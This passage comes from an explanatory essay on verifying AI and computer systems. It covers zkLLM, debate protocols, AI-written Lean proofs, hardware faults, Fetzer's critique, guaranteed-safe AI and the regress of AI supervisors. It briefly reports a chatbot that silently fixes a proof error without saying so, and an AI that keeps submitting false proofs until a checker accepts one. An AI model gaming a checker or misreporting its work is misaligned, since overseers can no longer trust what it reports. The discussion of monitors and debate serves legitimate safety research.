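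Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang built a system of this kind, *zkLLM* (2024), for language models. It uses sum-check for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it produced a proof in under 15 minutes on a graphics processor. The proof took up less than 200 kilobytes, and a user could check it in seconds. The model does the same computation in less than a second, so proving it takes roughly a thousand times as long, or longer. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, nearly 80 times as many.

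Such a proof assumes that the company can't break the cryptography. It supports only the claim about the run, so it can confirm that the model gave certain advice even if that advice is dangerous.

### Models that prove their answers

The greatest common divisor has a simple certificate. To show that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, it is enough to check that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor is larger than 6. No wrong answer can pass both checks. For example, 3 divides both numbers, but multiples of 84 and 30 never add up to 3.

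In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum trained a small transformer to output such certificates with its answers. It learned from examples of accepted proofs, and could also learn from the verifier's verdicts on its own attempts. When trained on detailed worked examples, it gave a correct answer and an acceptable proof for about 96% of the pairs.

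Ordinary accuracy is an average, so a user can't tell from it which answers are wrong. Here the verifier rejects every wrong answer, or nearly every one if it uses random questions, and this holds for any model on any input. Training affects only how often the model succeeds. However, the method needs a verifier for the task, and there is none for questions such as whether a business plan is sensible.

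### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for such questions in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which one won.

Their theoretical argument replaces the human with a polynomial-time judge. In the game written as seven functions, the debaters are the two players, and the judge evaluates the formula once, on the six values they picked. If both play perfectly, the winner shows whether A returns true or false. With the debaters' help, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE. This assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that both debaters can find the best moves, which is as hard as the hardest problems in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues also tried debate on images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier that saw only six pixels identified 59.4% of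 the digits correctly, and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

An honest debater may not have the computing power to win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras found protocols in which the honest debater does only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power.

An older method lets a judge settle a dispute about a long computation by carrying out only one step of it. Suppose two provers disagree about the result of a trillion steps. The judge asks both for the machine's configuration halfway through. If their answers differ, the error is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. The judge then repeats the question on the half that contains the error. After about 40 questions, the provers disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out. Brown-Cohen and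 colleagues extend this method to computations in which some steps are human judgements, of which the judge has to make only a few. They assume that one prover is honest and that people can write the task as explicit steps that a judge can assess reliably.

Real arguments often lack such steps. Beth Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into so many plausible parts that the honest debater knows one is wrong but can't find which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, changes the rules to deal with this. A prover divides the claim into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover has to show that one of these estimates is wrong to make progress, so the estimator never has to find the error itself.

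Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the estimated probabilities of an argument's parts don't reverse its conclusion. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether training would produce debaters that play as the proof assumes.

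### Mathematics written by AI

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By 2026, AI systems could write such proofs for problems that people had failed to solve. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, each open for at least ten years. Quartz reported that the Lean versions contained no "sorry", the keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof.

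A much larger release on 6 October was less complete. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave about the same figure in late November.

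For the rest, people have to read the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after releasing them because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. One 62-page manuscript argues that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that it depends on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed.

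If a result has a Lean proof, a reader can skip the argument but still has to read the statement. For example, one manuscript takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the primes are distributed. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a misleading formulation. But when they wrote, nobody had confirmed for the release as a whole that the formal statements matched the original problems.

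A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the error without saying so and produced a valid proof.

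Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written proof requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and uses a different sum. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

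Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. A mathematician can still compare one paper with its Lean version.

In late October, OpenAI announced an AI-written refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which would have supported Gumbau Mezquita's claim about sub-exponential verification. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog run by two complexity theorists, treats the hypothesis as almost certainly false, though its author had not checked the proof. The algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time of about 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), ignoring constant factors in the exponent and a polynomial factor. The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper.

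This is unlikely to speed up verification soon. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for 1,000 variables is about 1,050, which is worse than trying every combination. For a million variables it is about 970,000, only 3% lower than for trying every combination. P versus NP remains open. But the hypothesis was one of the main reasons for believing that the W-hierarchy does not collapse, so the evidence behind the result of Demri and colleagues on reachability is now weaker.

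In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the proof's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof".

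### Verified code written by AI

The same division of labour works for programs. A person writes the specification, a model writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the result. If the checker accepts, the code is right on every input the specification covers, even if the model is unreliable.

Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues tested this in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), with more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver fills in many proof steps. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and on 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the models only had to supply the proofs, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved a lot since then, so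 these figures probably understate what they can do now.

Most of these tasks are much smaller than an operating-system kernel. AI systems have written far longer proofs in mathematics. NDTV reports that in September 2026 Claude completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a 13-million-line project, in 11 days with little human help. A software specification is often harder to write than a theorem's statement. A careless specification of a sorting routine might require only that the output be in order, and a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

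These proofs cover the code, not the model that wrote it. A language model too large for any neural-network verifier to analyse can still write a sorting routine and a proof that it works on lists of any length. If the model sorts lists itself, the user has to check each sorted list separately.

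## What a proof does not cover in a physical machine

A proof that a sorting routine handles lists of every length covers the code but not the chip that runs it. The chip may contain a design error or a manufacturing fault, or behave in ways the programmer's model of it leaves out. In the 1980s, critics of program verification argued that no proof could guarantee that a physical machine would run a program correctly.

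### Fetzer's objection

In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that one can in principle deduce from a program's text everything it will do in a given environment. The philosopher James Fetzer thought this confused algorithms with programs in a computer's memory. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove theorems about it. A program in memory is one of the physical causes of what the computer does, and only experience can show how physical causes behave. In *Program verification: the very idea* (1988), Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

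The definition of an "add" instruction lets us prove that adding 2 and 2 leaves 4 in a register. But the result on a particular computer also depends on its power supply, its temperature and the condition of its transistors, which the definition does not cover.

In *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man. They said nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that he was attacking Hoare's position. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless, and said that nobody should pursue it in the belief that it can guarantee performance.

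Hoare had been more careful than this suggests. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012) quotes him as writing that even with proofs for the program, the compiler and the hardware, confidence would be limited by "the reliability of the electronics". But the view Fetzer attacked did have some support. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), an unfinished draft, gives the goal of the field as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases. It also lists five ways in which a verified program can still fail: the machine may break down, its manual may describe it wrongly, the compiler may contain an error, the verifier may contain an error (Fetzer had asked who verifies the verifiers), or the specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

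Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gives the best account of where the two sides differ. He reports a reply by William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young that a physical AND gate doesn't always behave like the logical function "and", but that the difference is small. Anyone who thinks such a difference makes mathematical models useless would have to give up physics too. Barwise agrees that verification is applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits it, and evidence of the fit has to come from experience. For computers this evidence is unusually good, because engineers build the machine to match the model.

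Fetzer is right that a proof can't give certainty about a physical object. Neither can testing or any other method, so this is a weak reason to avoid proofs. A more useful question is how often and in what ways real machines depart from their models.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected off the moon. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof of the software would probably not have prevented the false alarm, because the designers' model of the sky did not include the moon.

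Smith describes a model as standing between a program and the world. A correctness proof shows that the program agrees with its specification, and both are written in terms of that model. The proof does not cover how the model relates to the world, and Smith thought no theory of that relation existed. A simulation has the same limitation because it is also built from the model.

Even within the model, the specification may be wrong. Smith gives the example of a program that splits a number C into factors A and B, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith thought it misleading to call such proofs "correctness" proofs and preferred "relative consistency".

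McCarthy's draft separates the two questions using the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs, for example that it never clears an aircraft to land before the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio and whether the pilots obey. One can prove that the first specification implies the second, but only within a theory of how aircraft and pilots behave.

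Barwise thought this was the real difficulty. He wrote that a model of the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" next to an adequate model of a program's users. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later took a similar view in a column that egdaylight quotes on a blog about the history of computing. She attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

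### A design error: the Pentium's division table

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that his computer's Pentium processor made mistakes in division. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.33382, but the chip gave 1.33374.

The Pentium calculated quotients in base 4, one digit per step, using digits from −2 to 2. At each step, it multiplied the remainder by 4, looked up the next digit in a table with 2,048 cells, and subtracted that digit times the divisor. The new remainder could be at most 2/3 of the divisor in size, because the later digits could account for no more than 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3 of the divisor.

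Five cells contained 0 instead of 2. Suppose the divisor is 1 and the remainder is 0.65, which multiplied by 4 gives 2.6. The digit 2 leaves a remainder of 0.6, which is within the limit, but the digit 0 leaves 2.6, which no later digits can make up for.

Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, so a billion random tests would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of revealing the error. Intel expected an ordinary spreadsheet user to see one error in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip, calculated that some users might see one every 24 days, because the numbers in spreadsheets are not random. Intel eventually set aside $475 million, mostly to replace the chips.

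Testing every case is infeasible. An instruction that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At 10¹⁸ tests a second, testing them all would take about eleven trillion years.

A proof can cover all the pairs by checking each cell of the table once. The check is that the cell's digit keeps the remainder within 2/3 of the divisor, for every remainder and divisor that lead to that cell. If the remainder starts within this limit and every step keeps it there, the division is correct for all inputs. The limit is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof. The five bad cells would have failed the check.

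Chip makers took up such methods after the Pentium affair. In 1995, J Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used a theorem prover to verify the division routine of AMD's K5 processor. In 2009, Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that they had made formal verification the main way of checking the part of the Core i7 that executes instructions. The work took about twenty person-years, roughly as much as the seL4 proof, and for that part they dropped the usual random tests with measured coverage.

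### A manufacturing fault: cores that miscalculate

The affected Pentiums all had the same design error, so a single proof about the design could have prevented it in every chip. A manufacturing fault affects an individual chip, and a proof about the design can't be used to identify which chip has the fault.

Some of these faults produce wrong answers without a crash or warning, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few processor cores with such faults per several thousand machines. One core consistently made the same error when encrypting data. Decrypting the data on that core reversed the error and recovered the original, but decrypting it on any other machine produced gibberish, so a test run only on the faulty core would have passed.

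Engineers at Meta described a similar case in the same year. Their software calculated a file's size using 1.1⁵³, which rounds down to 156. One core gave 0, so the software treated the file as empty and some data went missing. The same core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. A later study at Alibaba of more than a million processors found that 3.6 in every ten thousand were faulty.

These faults can depend on the data, the temperature and the voltage, and some appear only after months of use. The rule that N clean tests limit the failure rate to about 3/N therefore applies only to the chip tested, under the test conditions and at its age when tested.

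Training a large AI model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so even rare faults turn up. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 graphics processors, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and traced six of them to silent data corruption. That count excludes undetected corruption. In 2025, Meta's engineers put the rate of silent data corruption at about one device in a thousand, which would mean about 16 devices in a cluster of 16,384.

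In the same year, Jeffrey Ma and colleagues studied the effect on training by comparing machines that had failed Amazon's hardware tests with healthy ones. Most of the errors in individual calculations were small, but models trained on the faulty machines could end up with different weights, and in some runs the training error suddenly jumped.

Checking results can catch faults that no proof about the design would. Much of AI training consists of multiplying matrices, and Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast test for this in the 1970s. To check that A times B equals C, one picks a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and A by the result, and compares this with C times r. A wrong C has at most a one-in-two chance of passing, so twenty rounds reduce the chance to below one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, twenty rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, while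 computing the product the ordinary way takes a trillion. With rounded numbers the two sides never agree exactly, so the test needs a tolerance and may miss very small errors. It should also run on a different chip, as Google's encryption case shows.

### A wrong model of a working chip

A chip can also match its design perfectly and still behave in a way that the verifier's model excludes. Suppose x and y both start at 0 and two threads run at the same time:

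```
Thread 1                Thread 2
x = 1                   y = 1
read y                  read x
```

If the processor carries out the instructions in a single sequence that keeps each thread's order, at least one thread must read a 1, because the later read comes after both assignments. On many processors, however, both threads can read 0, because each core holds its new value in a buffer and goes on to the next instruction before the other core can see that value. Cousot (2015) notes that verification researchers often assume a single sequence, although this assumption no longer holds on modern machines. A program proved correct under that assumption may fail on a real chip.

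Other effects fall outside the instruction set. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does to registers and memory, but usually not how long it takes. A program's running time can depend on secret data, so another program that measures time may reveal something about those data, even though both programs follow the model's rules. In 2018, researchers showed that this kind of leakage affected processors from most major manufacturers.

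Memory can also fail to match the model, which assumes that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported in 2014 that reading one row of a memory chip very often could disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. They found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, from three manufacturers. The errors occurred because the cells had become very small and close together, not because the modules were broken in the ordinary sense.

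### What seL4 takes for granted

The seL4 team publishes what its proofs assume. The details vary between versions of the kernel, but the main assumptions about the machine are these:

| Assumption | What could go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| The processor and memory work as specified, and nobody has tampered with them | A faulty core or a flipped bit changes the kernel's data |
| The kernel's assembly code and start-up code are right | The kernel begins in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
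| The kernel handles the caches and the address-translation hardware correctly | The processor uses an outdated copy of some data |
| Devices that can write directly to memory are trustworthy, or other hardware restrains them | A network card overwrites the kernel |

The theorem that seL4 can keep one program from reading another's data covers only the channels in the model. It does not cover what a program can learn by measuring time, which the seL4 team has treated as a separate research problem.

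A verified kernel therefore still needs tests. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked Gerwin Klein what the team tests. Klein's list includes code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified configurations, speed, and how the kernel works with other software. The team also tests verified code to check that its interface is what people intended, which tests the specification.

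Paulson thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. He adds that testing is limited too, because a computer that passes its tests can still fail when conditions change slightly. An experienced driver can judge from a short drive how a car will cope with a steep hill, but Paulson compares a computer to a car that runs well until exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

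Exaggerated claims about verification can also do harm. In the 1980s, researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed Viper, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses, and intended from the start to have it formally verified. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* used the project to examine the limits of such proofs. According to Paulson, she was criticizing misleading claims about what had been verified. In 1991, a company that had licensed Viper sued the ministry over its claim that the design had been proved correct, but went bankrupt before the case came to court.

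### Verifying an AI against a model of the world

The gap between model and reality is much larger for an AI system that acts in the world than for a chip. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes including a model of the world in the proof. The approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or a limit on the probability that it violates it.

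Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 2 metres a second, and the world model assumes that it brakes at between 3 and 6 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, its longest stopping distance is 2²/(2 × 3), or about 67 centimetres. A verifier can therefore prove that the robot never hits anyone who stands still if it brakes 70 centimetres away from them. On a wet floor, the braking might fall to 1 metre per second squared, and the robot would need 2 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, but it would not cover this case because the model's braking range would be wrong.

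The designers could widen the range to include wet floors. The model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its range includes the true value. But to stop within 67 centimetres on any floor in that range, the robot would have to slow down to about 1.2 metres a second. A more cautious model makes the guarantee more reliable but the machine less useful, much as making a verifier sound means that it rejects some good programs.

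Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Like Fetzer and Smith, he starts from the fact that proofs are about symbols. He argues that the dangers people worry about most, such as an AI that helps to create a pathogen or manipulates people, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model well enough. Even a good model would need measurements nobody has of the starting conditions. He also points out that anyone can recheck a software proof on their own computer, but a guarantee about a physical device holds only while the device is unchanged, so someone would have to keep inspecting it.

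Supporters can answer part of this. Allowing wide ranges of values makes up for some missing measurements, and a monitor can switch a system to a safe mode when its observations no longer fit the model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have suggested hardware that deletes its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. This would reduce the need for inspections, though the detector is also a physical device that has to be modelled. The proposal also doesn't require a model of everything. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave 59 million pounds to a programme on these ideas. The programme, initially led by Dalrymple, looked for uses in limited areas where engineers already have good models, such as managing electricity grids.

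None of this helps much with an AI that talks freely to people. Its world model would have to predict how listeners react, which Barwise found much harder than modeling the solar system.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a system that keeps many hypotheses about the world, instead of trusting a single model, and updates their probabilities as data come in. The system blocks an action if any hypothesis that is still plausible predicts too high a risk of harm. The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the system keeps, so it would not have held at Thule if every hypothesis had left out the moon.

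### Complexity, measurement and specification

Finding the error in the Pentium's table was a problem of complexity. The design contained all the information needed, and the only obstacle was the number of cases to check. Better algorithms, faster computers and AI-written proofs all help with errors of this kind.

Finding a faulty core or learning how well a robot brakes on a wet floor requires measurement. Reasoning about the design cannot replace it, and the result is always a rate or a range, with some chance of being wrong. The specification must define what counts as a factor, a safe landing or harm to a person, and neither computing power nor measurement can settle those definitions alone.

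A wrong model of a device can pass through all three. Someone first has to observe that two threads can both read 0. Then researchers have to write down which orders of reading and writing a processor allows, and manufacturers have to accept that description as binding. Peter Sewell and colleagues have done much of this work for Intel and Arm processors since the late 2000s. With such a description, whether a program is safe on those processors is again a mathematical question, but usually a harder one than before, because a verifier has to consider many more orders of events.

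## Who verifies the verifier

Isabelle, the program that checked the seL4 proof, may itself contain errors. Verifying Isabelle with another program would lead to the *verification regress*, an endless series in which each verifier needs another to verify it.

Three separate arguments lead to the regress. The first is that any verifier may be wrong. The second is that, by a theorem of logic, no consistent system can prove its own consistency. The third is that a verifier may need a bigger computer than the one it verifies. Writers often treat these arguments as one, although they have different answers.

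### Any verifier may be wrong

Yampolskiy collected several versions of the argument from error. Cristian Calude and colleagues observed that whoever checks a proof may make a mistake, so somebody else has to check the checker. Eventually there is nobody left to do the checking, and everyone so far could have been wrong. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of science, asked whether a strict idea of mechanical proof would also require formally verifying the proof-checking software.

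Yampolskiy calls the resulting limit *unverifiability*. In his view, adding verifiers to a chain raises the probability of being right but never gives certainty. He adds that the last verifier is usually a single human, whose brain nobody knows how to verify. A verifier that checks itself doesn't remove the need for another one, because an error could make it wrongly report that it is correct.

How high the probability can get depends on whether the verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose each verifier misses a given error with probability 0.01. The table compares verifiers whose mistakes are independent with verifiers that also have a 0.001 chance of sharing a flaw that hides the error from all of them.

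| Number of checkers | All miss the error, if independent | All miss the error, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 999 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

If the checkers may share a flaw, adding a second one makes the risk ten times smaller, but a third reduces it by only 9%, and further checkers hardly reduce it at all. Replacing one of them with a checker that works differently would be better than adding more.

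In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different programmers make mistakes independently. They had 27 people write the same program separately and ran all the versions on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than would be expected if the mistakes were independent.

The figures in the table also assume that nobody is looking for errors that the checkers miss. An attacker can try one false proof after another, and so can an AI system whose developers reward it whenever a checker accepts its proof. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

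Yampolskiy also quotes an older argument that long proofs are less likely to be right. That holds for proofs checked by people. Someone who misjudges one step in 10,000 has about one chance in 500 million of checking 200,000 steps without a mistake, and the seL4 proof is roughly that long. A mechanical checker's errors don't accumulate in this way, because it applies the same few rules at every step. If its code for a rule is correct, it applies that rule correctly throughout the proof, barring hardware faults.

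Yampolskiy regards unverifiability as more general than Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It covers more cases but establishes much less about each. The argument from error applies even to the sum 3 + 7 = 10, since everyone who has checked it was fallible. That is a reason not to claim absolute certainty, but it doesn't help distinguish a careful verification from a careless one. To do that, one has to ask what else would have to go wrong for an error to survive.

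### What Gödel's second theorem rules out

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931, Gödel showed that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a computer can list its proofs. One can express consistency in arithmetic by numbering all possible proofs and stating that no number belongs to a proof of 0 = 1.

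The argument uses a sentence G, which states that a theory F has no proof of G. Suppose F did prove G. A computer could check that proof step by step, and F contains enough arithmetic to reproduce the computation, so F would also prove that G has a proof in F, which is the negation of G. F would then be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G.

This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out within F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then F has no proof of G", which amounts to "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which F can't do if it is consistent.

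Gumbau Mezquita includes this theorem in his case that nobody can verify a general AI. But even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would not settle any doubts, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

The theorem also leaves open a question that matters more to users of a checker, which is whether its code follows the rules of its logic. Here is a checker for a very simple logic:

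```
1  for each line of the proof, in order:
2      if the line is an axiom: go on to the next line
3      if X and "X implies this line" both appear earlier: go on to the next line
4      otherwise: reject the proof and stop
5  accept the proof
```

One can prove that whenever this program accepts a proof, every line follows from the axioms. If all the earlier lines follow from the axioms, then so does the current one, because a line accepted at step 2 is an axiom, and a line accepted at step 3 follows from two earlier lines. This argument doesn't depend on the axioms being true or consistent. If someone added "0 = 1" to the axioms, the program would start accepting proofs of nonsense, but every line would still follow from the axioms. A theory can therefore prove that a checker for that same theory works as intended.

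In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light, a proof assistant whose central checking code has about 400 lines, to verify a detailed model of that code. To show that the logic is consistent, he had to change the axioms. HOL Light can prove the consistency of a version of itself that lacks the axiom that infinite sets exist, and it can prove the consistency of the full version if given an extra axiom about much larger sets. The second proof won't convince anyone who doubts the extra axiom, so people believe the axioms are consistent mostly because mathematicians have used such axioms for a century without finding a contradiction.

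### What users of a trusted system can prove

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply Gödel's argument to AI systems and the people who rely on them. Their paper, part of a 2026 symposium on responsible computing, considers a system A that either answers a question or abstains. It uses three definitions:

- A is *accurate* if every answer it gives is right.
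- A group of people *trusts* A if everyone in the group assumes that A is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof or on tests, and it may be false.
- A has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, A also has some chance of solving it.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. One of their proofs concerns the question whether a program halts on every input. In slightly simplified form, it uses this program:

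```
1  read a program P and a text T
2  if T is not a complete record of A examining P: stop
3  if that record does not end in "P always halts": stop
4  run P on the input (P, T)
5  output something different from what P has just output
```

If A is accurate, this program always halts, because it reaches line 4 only after A has confirmed that P always halts. But A can never confirm this about the program itself. If it did, someone could run the program on its own text and the record of A's verdict. The program would then have to output something different from its own output on the same input, which is impossible. An accurate A therefore cannot give a verdict on the program, even though anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program always halts.

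Panigrahy and Sharan obtain similar results for other properties, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also consider systems that give probabilities. If such a system always halts and its probabilities are never off by more than 0.25, then some program halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

The proofs are correct, but the humans in them have an advantage because their own proof assumes that the AI system, A, is accurate, not because they reason better. If that assumption is false, the program may run for ever. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that if the AI were given the same assumption, one would only need a new program built around the new system. They also distance themselves from John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds can do what no machine can. A common objection to that argument is that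 people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

The result shows that users can't rely on an accurate AI verifier to prove its own accuracy. If it could, it could add the few lines above and certify the program, which no accurate system can do. Its users need other grounds for trusting it, such as tests or a different verifier. The verifier loses little coverage, since the program it has to abstain on was built to defeat it. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their results concern the worst case, and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

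### Does every computer need a bigger one?

Melo and colleagues describe a regress of resources in their 2024 paper. They accept that real computers are finite, but argue that proving a property of one computer takes a much bigger computer. Proving anything about that computer takes an even bigger one, so there will always be a computer whose properties nobody has proved.

This exaggerates the memory needed. For a machine that receives no input, a verifier with a step counter needs only about twice the machine's memory. If the original machine has 400 bits, the tenth verifier in the chain needs about 410,000 bits, or 51 kilobytes.

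Stepping through every configuration of even a 400-bit machine would take too long to be feasible, so exhaustive checking fails at the first level, before any regress of verifiers begins.

Melo and colleagues base their argument on an adversarial program that contains the verifier and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. As in the clock argument, this program is at least as big as the verifier inside it, so the argument doesn't show that verifying any particular machine requires a bigger computer.

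A small computer can verify a much larger one if there is a short proof. Take the three-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, and extend it to a billion bits. The number of configurations now has about 300 million digits, but the invariant "the counter is even" still holds. Adding 2 never changes the last bit, so a checker can confirm this in a few kilobytes of memory.

The programs in a chain of verifiers can get smaller at each step. For example, a short program can check the certificate that a SAT solver produces.

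### A tower of AI supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita states the regress as a theorem about AI systems that supervise other AI systems. In his tower of supervisors, M₁ supervises the AI that people want to control, M₂ supervises M₁, and so on. He assumes that every supervisor modifies itself and is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. He concludes that no finite tower can certify that the AI at the bottom will stay safe, because nothing certifies the supervisor at the top. Making the tower infinite doesn't help, since no level is any easier to certify than the one below.

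The theorem rests on his earlier result about self-modification. He considers a fixed procedure that turns each program into its next version. For a wide range of such procedures, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the change will affect the program's safety. He notes that this is another instance of Rice's theorem, because "the next version is as safe as this one" is also a property of what the program computes.

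He defends the premise that a supervisor must match the system it supervises by arguing that a weaker one observes only part of the system's behaviour. For example, a supervisor that judges a system by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs would not detect a change in its output on an input outside that set.

This is a good argument about supervisors that only watch outputs, but a proof checker doesn't work that way. It can confirm that a sorting routine handles every list without running the routine on any of them. Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts that with proof-carrying code the verifier stays fast, but it blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long.

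He also infers that a Turing-complete supervisor must itself be a general AI, but being able to run any program does not make a system generally intelligent. Almost every programming language is Turing-complete, and an interpreter for a very simple one fits on a page.

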